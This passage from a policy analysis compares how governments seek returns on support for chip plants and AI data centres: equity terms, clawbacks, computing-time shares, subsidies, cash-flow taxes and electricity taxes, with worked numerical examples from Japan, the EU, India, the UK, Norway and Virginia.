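Critics ask whether the state or private investors lead Rapidus. By June the state had supplied about 60% of the capital, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*, but had accepted only 11.5% of the votes. I think the greater risk is an implied promise of rescue. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa called Rapidus a national endeavour that "cannot afford to fail", and the plan relies on government guarantees to help raise at least ¥2 trillion in loans. If Rapidus failed, taxpayers could lose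 the value of the state's shares and also have to repay some of the company's lenders.

### The European Union: repaying a surplus

A European government usually needs the European Commission's approval before it can give a company a large subsidy. In 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for ESMC, a joint venture between TSMC and the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP, to build a chip plant in Dresden. ESMC agreed to share with Germany any profits "beyond current expectations", according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). It also promised to take orders from any customer, give small companies and universities special access, and put crisis-related orders first in an emergency.

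The aid is supposed to cover only the funding gap, the amount that makes an otherwise unprofitable project just worth building. According to the European Commission's decision on an STMicroelectronics plant in Sicily, Italy used a ten-year business plan to compare the cost of making silicon carbide wafers at the plant with the cost of continuing to buy them. It discounted future cash at 9.9% a year, STMicroelectronics' average cost of capital. The rate greatly affects the result, because €100 million earned in ten years is worth €39 million today at 9.9% but €51 million at 7%. A company that overstates its cost of capital can therefore get more aid.

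The Commission's announcement gives no formula for ESMC's profit sharing. RVO's *Clawback-Mechanism for the IPCEI Hydrogen* (2022), the Dutch enterprise agency's draft for hydrogen projects, shows how such a term can work. The mechanism applies to companies receiving more than €50 million of aid. Officials add up the project's actual cash flows after tax, including the aid, and adjust them for the return the company needs. Any positive result is a surplus. In the version that the scheme's coordinator recommended, the company repays 60% of the surplus or all the aid with interest, whichever is lower.

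Suppose a plant costs €1 billion, and the company needs to double its money over ten years, a return of about 7% a year. It forecasts that the plant will yield €1.2 billion in cash after ten years, which is worth €600 million today, so the funding gap is €400 million. If the company receives that much aid, it invests €600 million of its own and needs €1.2 billion back. The table assumes that the aid plus interest comes to €500 million after ten years.

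| Cash after ten years | Surplus | 60% of the surplus | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.2 billion | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €1.5 billion | €300 million | €180 million | €180 million |
| €2.2 billion | €1 billion | €600 million | €500 million |

This formula is tougher than US upside sharing, whose thresholds were mostly well above the companies' own forecasts, but it still rewards a company for forecasting too low. If the company in the example had privately expected €1.5 billion, an honest forecast would have earned it only €250 million of aid and no surplus. By forecasting €1.2 billion, it gets an extra €150 million of aid, worth €300 million after ten years. It repays €180 million of that and keeps the other €120 million.

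The draft has two protections that American agreements could use. An independent auditor must approve the figures every year, and a company whose hydrogen prices are far from the market price must justify them or officials will use the market price instead. A similar pricing rule would be useful in Dresden, where Bosch, Infineon and NXP can be customers of the plant as well as owners. Low prices could move the plant's profits to them before Germany received a share.

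The company must also provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. Annual testing starts two years after the project is finished, but the main payment comes only at the end of the project. The bank's promise therefore matters, particularly when the company is a joint venture or a local subsidiary. The draft also allows yearly payments into an account that the company doesn't control.

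The Dresden plant should reach full capacity by 2029, so it is too early to know whether Germany will receive anything. The European Commission says it used the same condition, a promise to share unexpected profits, when it approved €76 million of German aid in 2026 for QuantumDiamonds, which makes chip inspection equipment.

Critics worry more about the size of the aid than about these terms. One executive at a large European chip company told fDi Intelligence that the ESMC package "has set a precedent" for other projects. A Mr Bösenberg, also quoted there, replied that the plant would not have come without subsidies, because the few regions able to host the industry offer comparable amounts. Both may be right, since the Commission can stop Germany and France from outbidding each other but has no power over offers from the United States or Asia.

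### AI gigafactories: a return in computing time

The European Union also wants to help build several AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In January 2026 its member governments changed the rules of EuroHPC, the public body that buys Europe's supercomputers, to let it support gigafactories. The EU can pay up to 17% of a site's capital cost if the host countries pay at least as much, and private investors provide the rest. In return, the public funders get computing time for researchers, start-ups and public services.

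For its existing supercomputers, EuroHPC sets the EU's share of computing time in proportion to its share of the total cost of buying and running the machine, up to a maximum of 50%. Using the building cost alone would give the EU a larger share. For example, if the EU paid €680 million towards a gigafactory with 100,000 chips that cost €4 billion to build and €2.8 billion to run over its life, its share would be 17% of the building cost, or 17,000 chips, but 10% of the total cost, or 10,000 chips. A contract that uses the larger share should specify who pays for the electricity when public users run their programs.

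A share of computing time is harder to evade than a share of profits, because a company can move profits to another division but can't easily hide whether 17,000 chips are available. The public can also benefit before the site makes a profit. At a rental price of €2 an hour, 17,000 chips running constantly would provide computing worth about €298 million a year. Unused hours are lost, so if public users filled only 40% of the available time, the value would fall to €119 million. Newer chips will also make each hour less valuable, unless the contract gives public users a share of replacement equipment.

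In 2025, companies and other groups sent the European Commission 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. The main doubt is whether Europe has enough AI developers to use their capacity. A government that accepts payment in computing time should find users for it before signing, or keep the right to sell any time it can't use.

### India: cheaper computing for developers

The IndiaAI Mission subsidises the users of data centres instead of their owners. India's cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion). Private companies buy the chips and offer them through a government portal, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. This helps developers that can't afford their own chips, and the government doesn't have to run a data centre. By late 2025 the programme offered about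 38,000 chips, compared with an original target of 10,000.

In return, the public is meant to get Indian AI models, particularly ones that work well in Indian languages. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received the largest early allocation, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips with a subsidy of about ₹990 million. In February 2026 it introduced two models it had trained from scratch.

There have also been reports of a government stake in Sarvam. A stake would give taxpayers a financial return if the company succeeded, which a computing subsidy does not. If Sarvam had been worth ₹50 billion before it received the subsidy, ₹990 million would have bought a little under 2% of the company at a fair price. If the government asked for much more, the subsidized chips would become expensive for Sarvam, and it might do better to rent them elsewhere.

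One criticism of the Indian approach is that much of the money ends up with foreign chip makers. Another is that officials have to choose which developers to help, and a large allocation to one start-up leaves fewer chips for its rivals. The subsidy has an advantage over a tax exemption for data centres, because the government pays only when an approved user rents the chips.

### United Kingdom: keeping tax in the area

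In Britain's AI Growth Zones, the government offers data-centre developers faster planning decisions and help getting a grid connection. It expects each zone to have access to at least 500 megawatts of power. In November 2025 it announced that, from April 2027, data centres in zones where the grid has spare power would get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in North East England. By January 2026 the government had named zones in Oxfordshire, North East England, North and South Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

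The main local return in England comes from business rates, a yearly tax on the rental value of commercial property. Central government normally takes half of any growth in this revenue, but councils are to keep all the growth from a zone. If a new data centre owes £10 million a year, the area would keep all of it instead of about £5 million. Each zone is also due £5 million to help local people and businesses use AI. Scotland and Wales run their own systems of business rates, so the English rule doesn't automatically apply there.

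This arrangement gives councils a reason to approve a project that may be unpopular with residents, and the developer still pays its normal tax. But business rates don't cover servers, so no British council can expect revenue like Loudoun County's. The developer may also gain far more than the area does. In North East England, the full electricity discount would save a constantly running 500-megawatt data centre about £61 million a year.

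Campaigners object to the zones' demand for power and water, and to the small number of permanent jobs that data centres create. Designating a zone does not guarantee that data centres will be built there, so success is better measured by how many open and how much extra business-rates revenue the zones' councils receive.

### What other governments could copy

The federal government could copy Japan's share terms fairly easily if Congress authorised it to own shares. It could pay the same price as private investors, hold mostly non-voting shares, and gain votes only after events named in the contract. Many American states couldn't, because their constitutions forbid them to own shares. Japan also persuaded 32 companies and other investors to put in money alongside the state. Without private investors, officials would have no independent check on the price.

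The European audit, market-price rule and letter of credit could go into almost any profit-sharing contract, including one with a county. A bank would charge the company for the letter, and the fee may be too high for a small project. Payment in computing time needs more preparation. A large state with public universities could probably use 10% of a data centre's computing time, but a rural county couldn't and would be better off with cash.

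The European Commission's control over subsidies is the hardest part to copy, because it depends on a treaty that lets the Commission block aid that member states want to give. No equivalent body restrains American states, so they can lose tax revenue by competing for projects. Congress could impose a similar control, perhaps by limiting the exemptions states may offer, or neighbouring states could agree on a common limit. A voluntary agreement would be weaker, since any state could leave it to win a large project.

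Britain's tax rule also depends on how the country divides revenue between central and local government. Central government normally takes half the growth in business rates, so it can offer to give up that half. Most American counties already keep their own property tax and would gain little from the same promise. A state could offer something similar by ending its sales tax exemption for data centres and sending part of the new revenue to the counties that host them.

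## Comparing the instruments on the same project

The deals and taxes in Virginia, Haskell County and at Intel apply to very different projects, so this section tests each kind of term on the same hypothetical project. A company spends $10 billion building it, without borrowing, and receives $1 billion of public support. The project's later cash flows are equally likely to be worth $6 billion, $12 billion or $20 billion. All amounts are in today's money, and the example ignores ordinary taxes.

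### One project under different terms

In return for its $1 billion, the government might ask for one of the following:

- a fixed tax worth $0.5 billion, or roughly $75 million a year for ten years at an 8% discount rate
- 20% of any value above $13 billion, up to a cap of $0.75 billion
- a warrant to buy 10% of the project for $1.3 billion
- a 10% stake in the project

| Terms (invented figures, $ billion) | Paid if worth 6 | Paid if worth 12 | Paid if worth 20 | Average payment | Government's average result after support | Company's average profit |
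|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 3.67 |
| Fixed tax | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 3.17 |
| Upside share | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.42 |
| Warrant | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.23 | −0.77 | 3.43 |
| 10% stake | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.27 | +0.27 | 2.40 |

Under the fixed tax, the company bears all the risk. Its best result is $14 billion better than its worst, the same gap as with no terms. The equity stake narrows the gap to $12.6 billion because the government takes a tenth of the company's result, whether good or bad.

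The upside share pays only in the best case, so its value depends heavily on how likely that case is. The probability of the best case would have to be above two-thirds, instead of one-third, for the upside share to raise more than the fixed tax on average. Without the cap, the upside share would pay $1.4 billion in the best case, the same as a warrant on 20% of the project.

The stake is the only term that earns back the $1 billion on average. But the company would have built this project without any support, because the project costs $10 billion and is worth $12.7 billion on average.

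### A project that needs the support

A better test is a weaker project that costs the same but has cash flows worth $4 billion, $9 billion or $15 billion. Those cash flows are worth $9.33 billion on average, so the company would lose an average of $0.67 billion by building without support. The table assumes that the company builds whenever its average profit is above zero.

| Terms | Company's average profit | Does it build? |
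|---|---|---|
| No support | −$0.67 billion | No |
| $1 billion, no terms | +$0.33 billion | Yes |
| $1 billion and the fixed tax | −$0.17 billion | No |
| $1 billion and the upside share | +$0.20 billion | Yes |
| $1 billion and the 10% stake | −$0.60 billion | No |

The stake does worst partly because it is the largest charge. A fairer comparison would set each term to raise an average of $0.5 billion from the stronger project. The stake would be just under 4%, and the upside share would be about 21% with no cap. On the weaker project, the fixed tax would still take $0.5 billion, but the stake would take $0.37 billion and the upside share only $0.14 billion. The company has $0.33 billion to spare on the weaker project, so it would build it only under the upside share.

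If officials knew exactly how much help the company needed, the choice of instrument would matter much less. To get the weaker project built, they could pay about $1.17 billion and charge the fixed tax, pay $0.8 billion and take the upside share, or pay $1.6 billion and take the 10% stake. Each would cost the government $0.67 billion on average, which is the project's shortfall. The instruments would differ only in how much the government pays at the start and how much risk it takes. In practice officials don't know the shortfall, and the upside share is the least likely of the three to stop a weak project from being built.

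### Brown's result

The stake fails to rescue the weaker project for a reason that comes from the work of the American economist E. Cary Brown, published in 1948. A government that pays $1 billion of a $10 billion cost and takes 10% of the receipts is paying and taking the same fraction. If the project costs C, its later cash flows are worth V and the government's fraction is t, the investor's profit is

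(1 − t)V − (1 − t)C = (1 − t)(V − C).

As long as t is below 100%, this has the same sign as V − C, the profit without the government, so the government's involvement doesn't change whether a project is profitable. The stronger project's average profit falls from $2.67 billion to $2.40 billion, and the weaker one's average loss shrinks from $0.67 billion to $0.60 billion.

The government can get this result without owning anything. Under a Brown tax, it taxes a project's positive cash flow and pays the company the same percentage of any negative cash flow. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024), describes such a tax as equivalent to a fully paid stake. Full expensing makes the federal corporate tax work in a similar way, but only for companies with enough profit to use the deduction.

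This is also why buying shares at a fair price can't rescue an unprofitable fab.

### Where real stakes and taxes depart from it

A free stake is the simplest departure. If the government takes 10% without paying for it, a project that costs $10 billion has to be worth at least $11.1 billion for the company to break even. Benninger and colleagues add that free shares usually cost the state money too, because it often has to lower other charges to compensate the investor.

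Few governments refund losses in cash, so a tax can fall on a project that only breaks even on average. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and is equally likely to be worth $4 billion, $10 billion or $16 billion. A 10% Brown tax costs the government $0.6 billion in the worst case and raises $0.6 billion in the best, so it collects nothing on average. Without the refund, the company still pays $0.6 billion in the best case but receives nothing in the worst, so it pays $0.2 billion on average.

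Boadway and Keen's *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (2009) gives a more extreme example. A company spends $10 million looking for a mineral deposit, with a 10% chance of finding one worth $160 million. A successful search makes a profit of $150 million, but if the government takes more than $60 million of it, searching loses money on average, because each success has to cover the cost of nine failures. The same applies to a government that takes shares only in start-ups that have already succeeded.

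Under a resource rent tax, the government lets the company carry losses forward with interest and deduct them from later income, instead of refunding them. This is similar to a "carried interest", in which the company pays the state's part of the cost and recovers it with interest from the state's part of the income. Neither requires much public money at the start, but the interest rate is hard to choose. At 8%, $10 billion of losses grows to $14.7 billion in five years, and at 4% to $12.2 billion. If the rate is too high, the tax may never apply, and if the rate is too low, the tax takes part of the normal return. If the project fails, the company may never earn enough to use the deductions.

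Brown's result also assumes the company chooses whether to build but not where. With a 10% tax, the company would build the stronger project at any untaxed site where it could earn more than $2.40 billion. This is less of a problem with a small stake taken in exchange for support than with a high tax rate.

Debt also reduces the value of the government's shares. If the stronger project borrowed $5 billion and always made repayments worth $5 billion in today's money, 10% of the shares would be worth $0.1 billion, $0.7 billion or $1.5 billion, an average of $0.77 billion instead of $1.27 billion. This is fair if the government pays less for its shares, since the owners have also put in less, but not if the company borrows from its own parent at a high interest rate. A resource rent tax avoids this problem because it allows no deduction for interest.

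Intel's deal departs from Brown's model for other reasons: the government took shares in the whole company, mostly for money it had already promised.

### Taxing rent from oil

Norway's tax on oil and gas is the closest practical example of Brown's tax. Companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8% on their cash flow after deducting the ordinary tax, according to Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. The combined rate is 78%. If a company spends 100 crowns on a new platform, its special tax falls by about 70 crowns that year. If it makes a loss, the state pays it the special tax's share of that loss the following year. The ordinary tax is less neutral because companies deduct their investment over six years and can only carry losses forward.

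The Norwegian state also owns part of many fields directly. Petoro, the state company that manages these stakes, describes the state in its *Annual report 2022* as an investor that receives the revenues and pays the expenses that come with its share. According to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*, the stakes are worth about 1.41 trillion crowns, or $150 billion, and brought in 243 billion crowns in 2025. This was 37% of the state's net petroleum income for the year, which the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts at about 664 billion crowns.

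Sharing in profits makes this income hard to predict. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues*, last updated in October 2025, forecast that taxes, fees and direct stakes would bring in about 496 billion kroner in 2026. By May 2026 the ministry expected 686 billion, although its total includes some other income. Norway can manage such swings because it saves the money. Petroleum tax goes into the national pension fund, according to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026*. An American county that needs the money to pay teachers next year would find such swings harder to manage.

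Norway also limits the shifting of profits. Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates, so officials can set "norm prices" for oil and tax the companies as if they had sold at those prices. The same method would work for computing time that companies also rent to outsiders by the hour, but it would be much harder to apply to a custom chip with only one buyer.

Australia found a tax like this harder to introduce. In 2010 its government proposed the Resource Super Profits Tax. *The Unworkable Solution*, a Centre for Independent Studies paper that opposes a similar tax on all companies, describes it as a variant of the Brown tax. After mining companies campaigned against the tax, the government replaced it with a narrower one, which the next government repealed in 2014.

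Like oil projects, AI infrastructure needs a large investment before it earns anything, and it can produce economic rent. Boadway and Keen point out that rent also comes from patents, good locations and barriers to competition. An oil field can't move, but a company can put its next data centre in another state and its patents in another country. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that, without international cooperation, technology companies would probably use tax havens and internal transfers to avoid taxes on AI and capital.

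Land with a large power connection is the part of the project most like an oil field. A government that owns such a site could auction it, much as some governments auction drilling rights. Competing bidders would offer part of the rent they expected, so officials wouldn't have to estimate that rent themselves.

### After the company has built

Once a data centre is built, its owner keeps running it as long as the income covers the running costs. A small charge on use can affect that decision more than a large share of profit. Epoch AI's cost model uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity is the only running cost, an old server is worth keeping on as long as it earns at least that much for each kilowatt-hour it uses.

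| Term | What an old server must earn per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| No tax, profit share or stake | 8.34 cents |
| Electricity tax of 1.1 cents | 9.44 cents |
| 10% revenue share | 9.27 cents |

An electricity tax or revenue share makes owners switch off some servers that are still useful, but a profit share doesn't, because it takes only part of what remains after costs. The effect on new servers is tiny, since a campus must earn about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to cover all the costs in Epoch AI's model.

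Government royalties on mining output cause the same problem. Boadway and Keen explain that a royalty can make a mine close while the ore is still worth more than it costs to dig. It is unclear how often this happens, and many mining laws let officials waive or postpone the royalty for a struggling mine.

Later investment depends on what the company can deduct before the government takes its share. For example, a company that owns a project worth $15 billion might consider spending $1 billion on an extra building that would bring in $1.1 billion. A 20% share of that revenue would give the government $220 million and turn the company's $100 million gain into a $120 million loss. If the company could deduct the building's cost first, the government would take only $20 million and the company would still gain $80 million.

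After construction, the government is also tempted to raise its charges, especially if the project does well, because harsh terms can no longer easily drive the company away. Boadway and Keen cite pressure on mining and oil companies in Zambia, Ecuador and Venezuela when prices were high in 2008. If the company in the example expected to lose half of the $20 billion outcome this way, the project's average value would fall by $3.3 billion, more than three times the support.

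Data-centre owners are less exposed to a sharp tax rise than mine or fab owners are. They replace their servers every few years, so they can put the next generation somewhere else.

### Virginia's two measures together

Virginia exempts data centres' equipment from sales tax but taxes their electricity. At 6%, the sales tax on $30 billion of equipment would be $1.8 billion. The electricity tax on a constant one-gigawatt load is about $96 million a year, or $193 million over the equipment's two-year life.

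The 6% rate applies in Northern Virginia, the Richmond area and Hampton Roads. Most other places charge 5.3%, according to Virginia Tax's *How do you file sales tax?*. At that rate, the sales tax would fall to $1.59 billion.

The $30 billion figure is also reasonable, but it depends on what counts as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt of server power. Cooling and other equipment typically raise the site's total capacity to about 1.3 gigawatts. A site with one gigawatt in total would therefore have roughly $23 billion of hardware, and the sales tax on it would be about $1.4 billion. Newer chips cost slightly more, about $32 billion at the Foxconn prices that Wccftech reports.

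The electricity figure is probably too high for a campus with a gigawatt of servers, because the servers don't all run at full power. Epoch AI assumes that they use 71% of their capacity on average, plus 14% for cooling and other needs. The campus would then draw about 0.81 gigawatts and owe $78 million a year, or $156 million over two years.

Before the electricity tax expires, the state would therefore collect 9 to 11 cents for every dollar of sales tax it gives up on the first set of servers. If it extended the tax to five years, about the life of the servers, it would collect $390–480 million. To recover the full $1.8 billion in that time, it would have to charge 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, around half the price of the electricity.

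The state does better overall than this because older data centres also pay the electricity tax. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, calculates that the most the state can keep, $600 million a year, is less than a third of what operators reported saving through the exemption in fiscal 2025. He warns against comparing the two figures too directly, partly because the savings vary with construction. The exemption also costs the state less than $1.8 billion per campus if, as in the break-even test, some campuses would not have come without it.

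Neither measure depends on profit. Virginia gives its largest benefit when the company buys servers, then charges the same rate per kilowatt-hour whether or not the campus makes money. This protects the state's revenue in a bad year for the AI industry, as long as the servers keep running, but gives the state no share of unusually high profits. A state study of the exemption and other ways to raise revenue is due in December 2026, so legislators could change the terms in 2027.

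### Choosing between the instruments

| Instrument | Timing | Who bears the risk | Administration | Main way to avoid it | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sales tax exemption | When the company buys equipment | Mostly the company | Easy, using the existing tax | Build elsewhere or delay replacing servers | Low |
| Electricity tax | Monthly, once the site is running | The company; the government loses only if use falls | Easy, using meters | Move computing to another state or country | Low, though the government gains from more power use |
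| Negotiated yearly payment | On fixed dates | The company, unless it defaults | Easy to collect, hard to negotiate | Sign through a subsidiary with few assets | Moderate, because officials may defend their own deal |
| Revenue share | As sales occur | Both share the risk of low sales; the company bears high costs | Moderate | Underprice sales or bill separately for extras | High if the payment buys a licence |
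| Upside share | Late, and perhaps never | The company bears losses; the government shares only large gains | Hard, with forecasts and years of audits | Move profits to another division | Low to moderate |
| Cash-flow tax with refunds | The government pays first and collects later | Both share gains and losses | Hard, because officials must check costs | Overstate costs or underprice internal sales | Low if it covers all companies alike |
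| Shares at a fair price | When the company pays dividends or the government sells | Both share gains and losses | Easier for a listed company than a private one | Move profits out of a part-owned project | High |
| Warrant | When the government uses it, if ever | The company bears losses; the government shares only large gains | Similar to shares | Sell new shares cheaply to insiders | Moderate, rising once the government owns shares |

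**A smaller sales tax exemption** suits a state that has available power and land and whose neighbours are also cutting their exemptions. It raises money early and needs no new tax office. It works badly where most projects would not come without the full exemption.

**An electricity tax** suits a state that already has many data centres and has promised not to tax their equipment. The rate has to stay low enough that companies don't move. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may look for the lowest tax, including abroad.

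A negotiated yearly payment is often the best choice for a county, because it has a budget to balance and few people to audit a company's profits.

**A revenue share** suits a product with high margins, such as an existing chip, better than a new fab.

**An upside share** makes the most sense when a project might need support but officials can't tell how much. The government must be able to wait a decade and audit the results, so this option probably suits a federal agency best.

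**A cash-flow tax with refunds** is the best way to share profits across an industry without deterring investment, and it would avoid most of the legal problems of share ownership. Congress could create one for data centres or chip plants. A single state would struggle to pay its part of a $30 billion equipment bill, and might never collect tax on the profits if the company moved them elsewhere.

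**Shares at a fair price** suit a company that is worth financing but can't raise enough money privately, or a group of young companies, a few of which may succeed enormously.

**A warrant** suits a government that wants part of a large gain without spending more at the start. It works well alongside a loan or grant to a publicly traded company, because the government can tell from the market price when the warrant is worth using.
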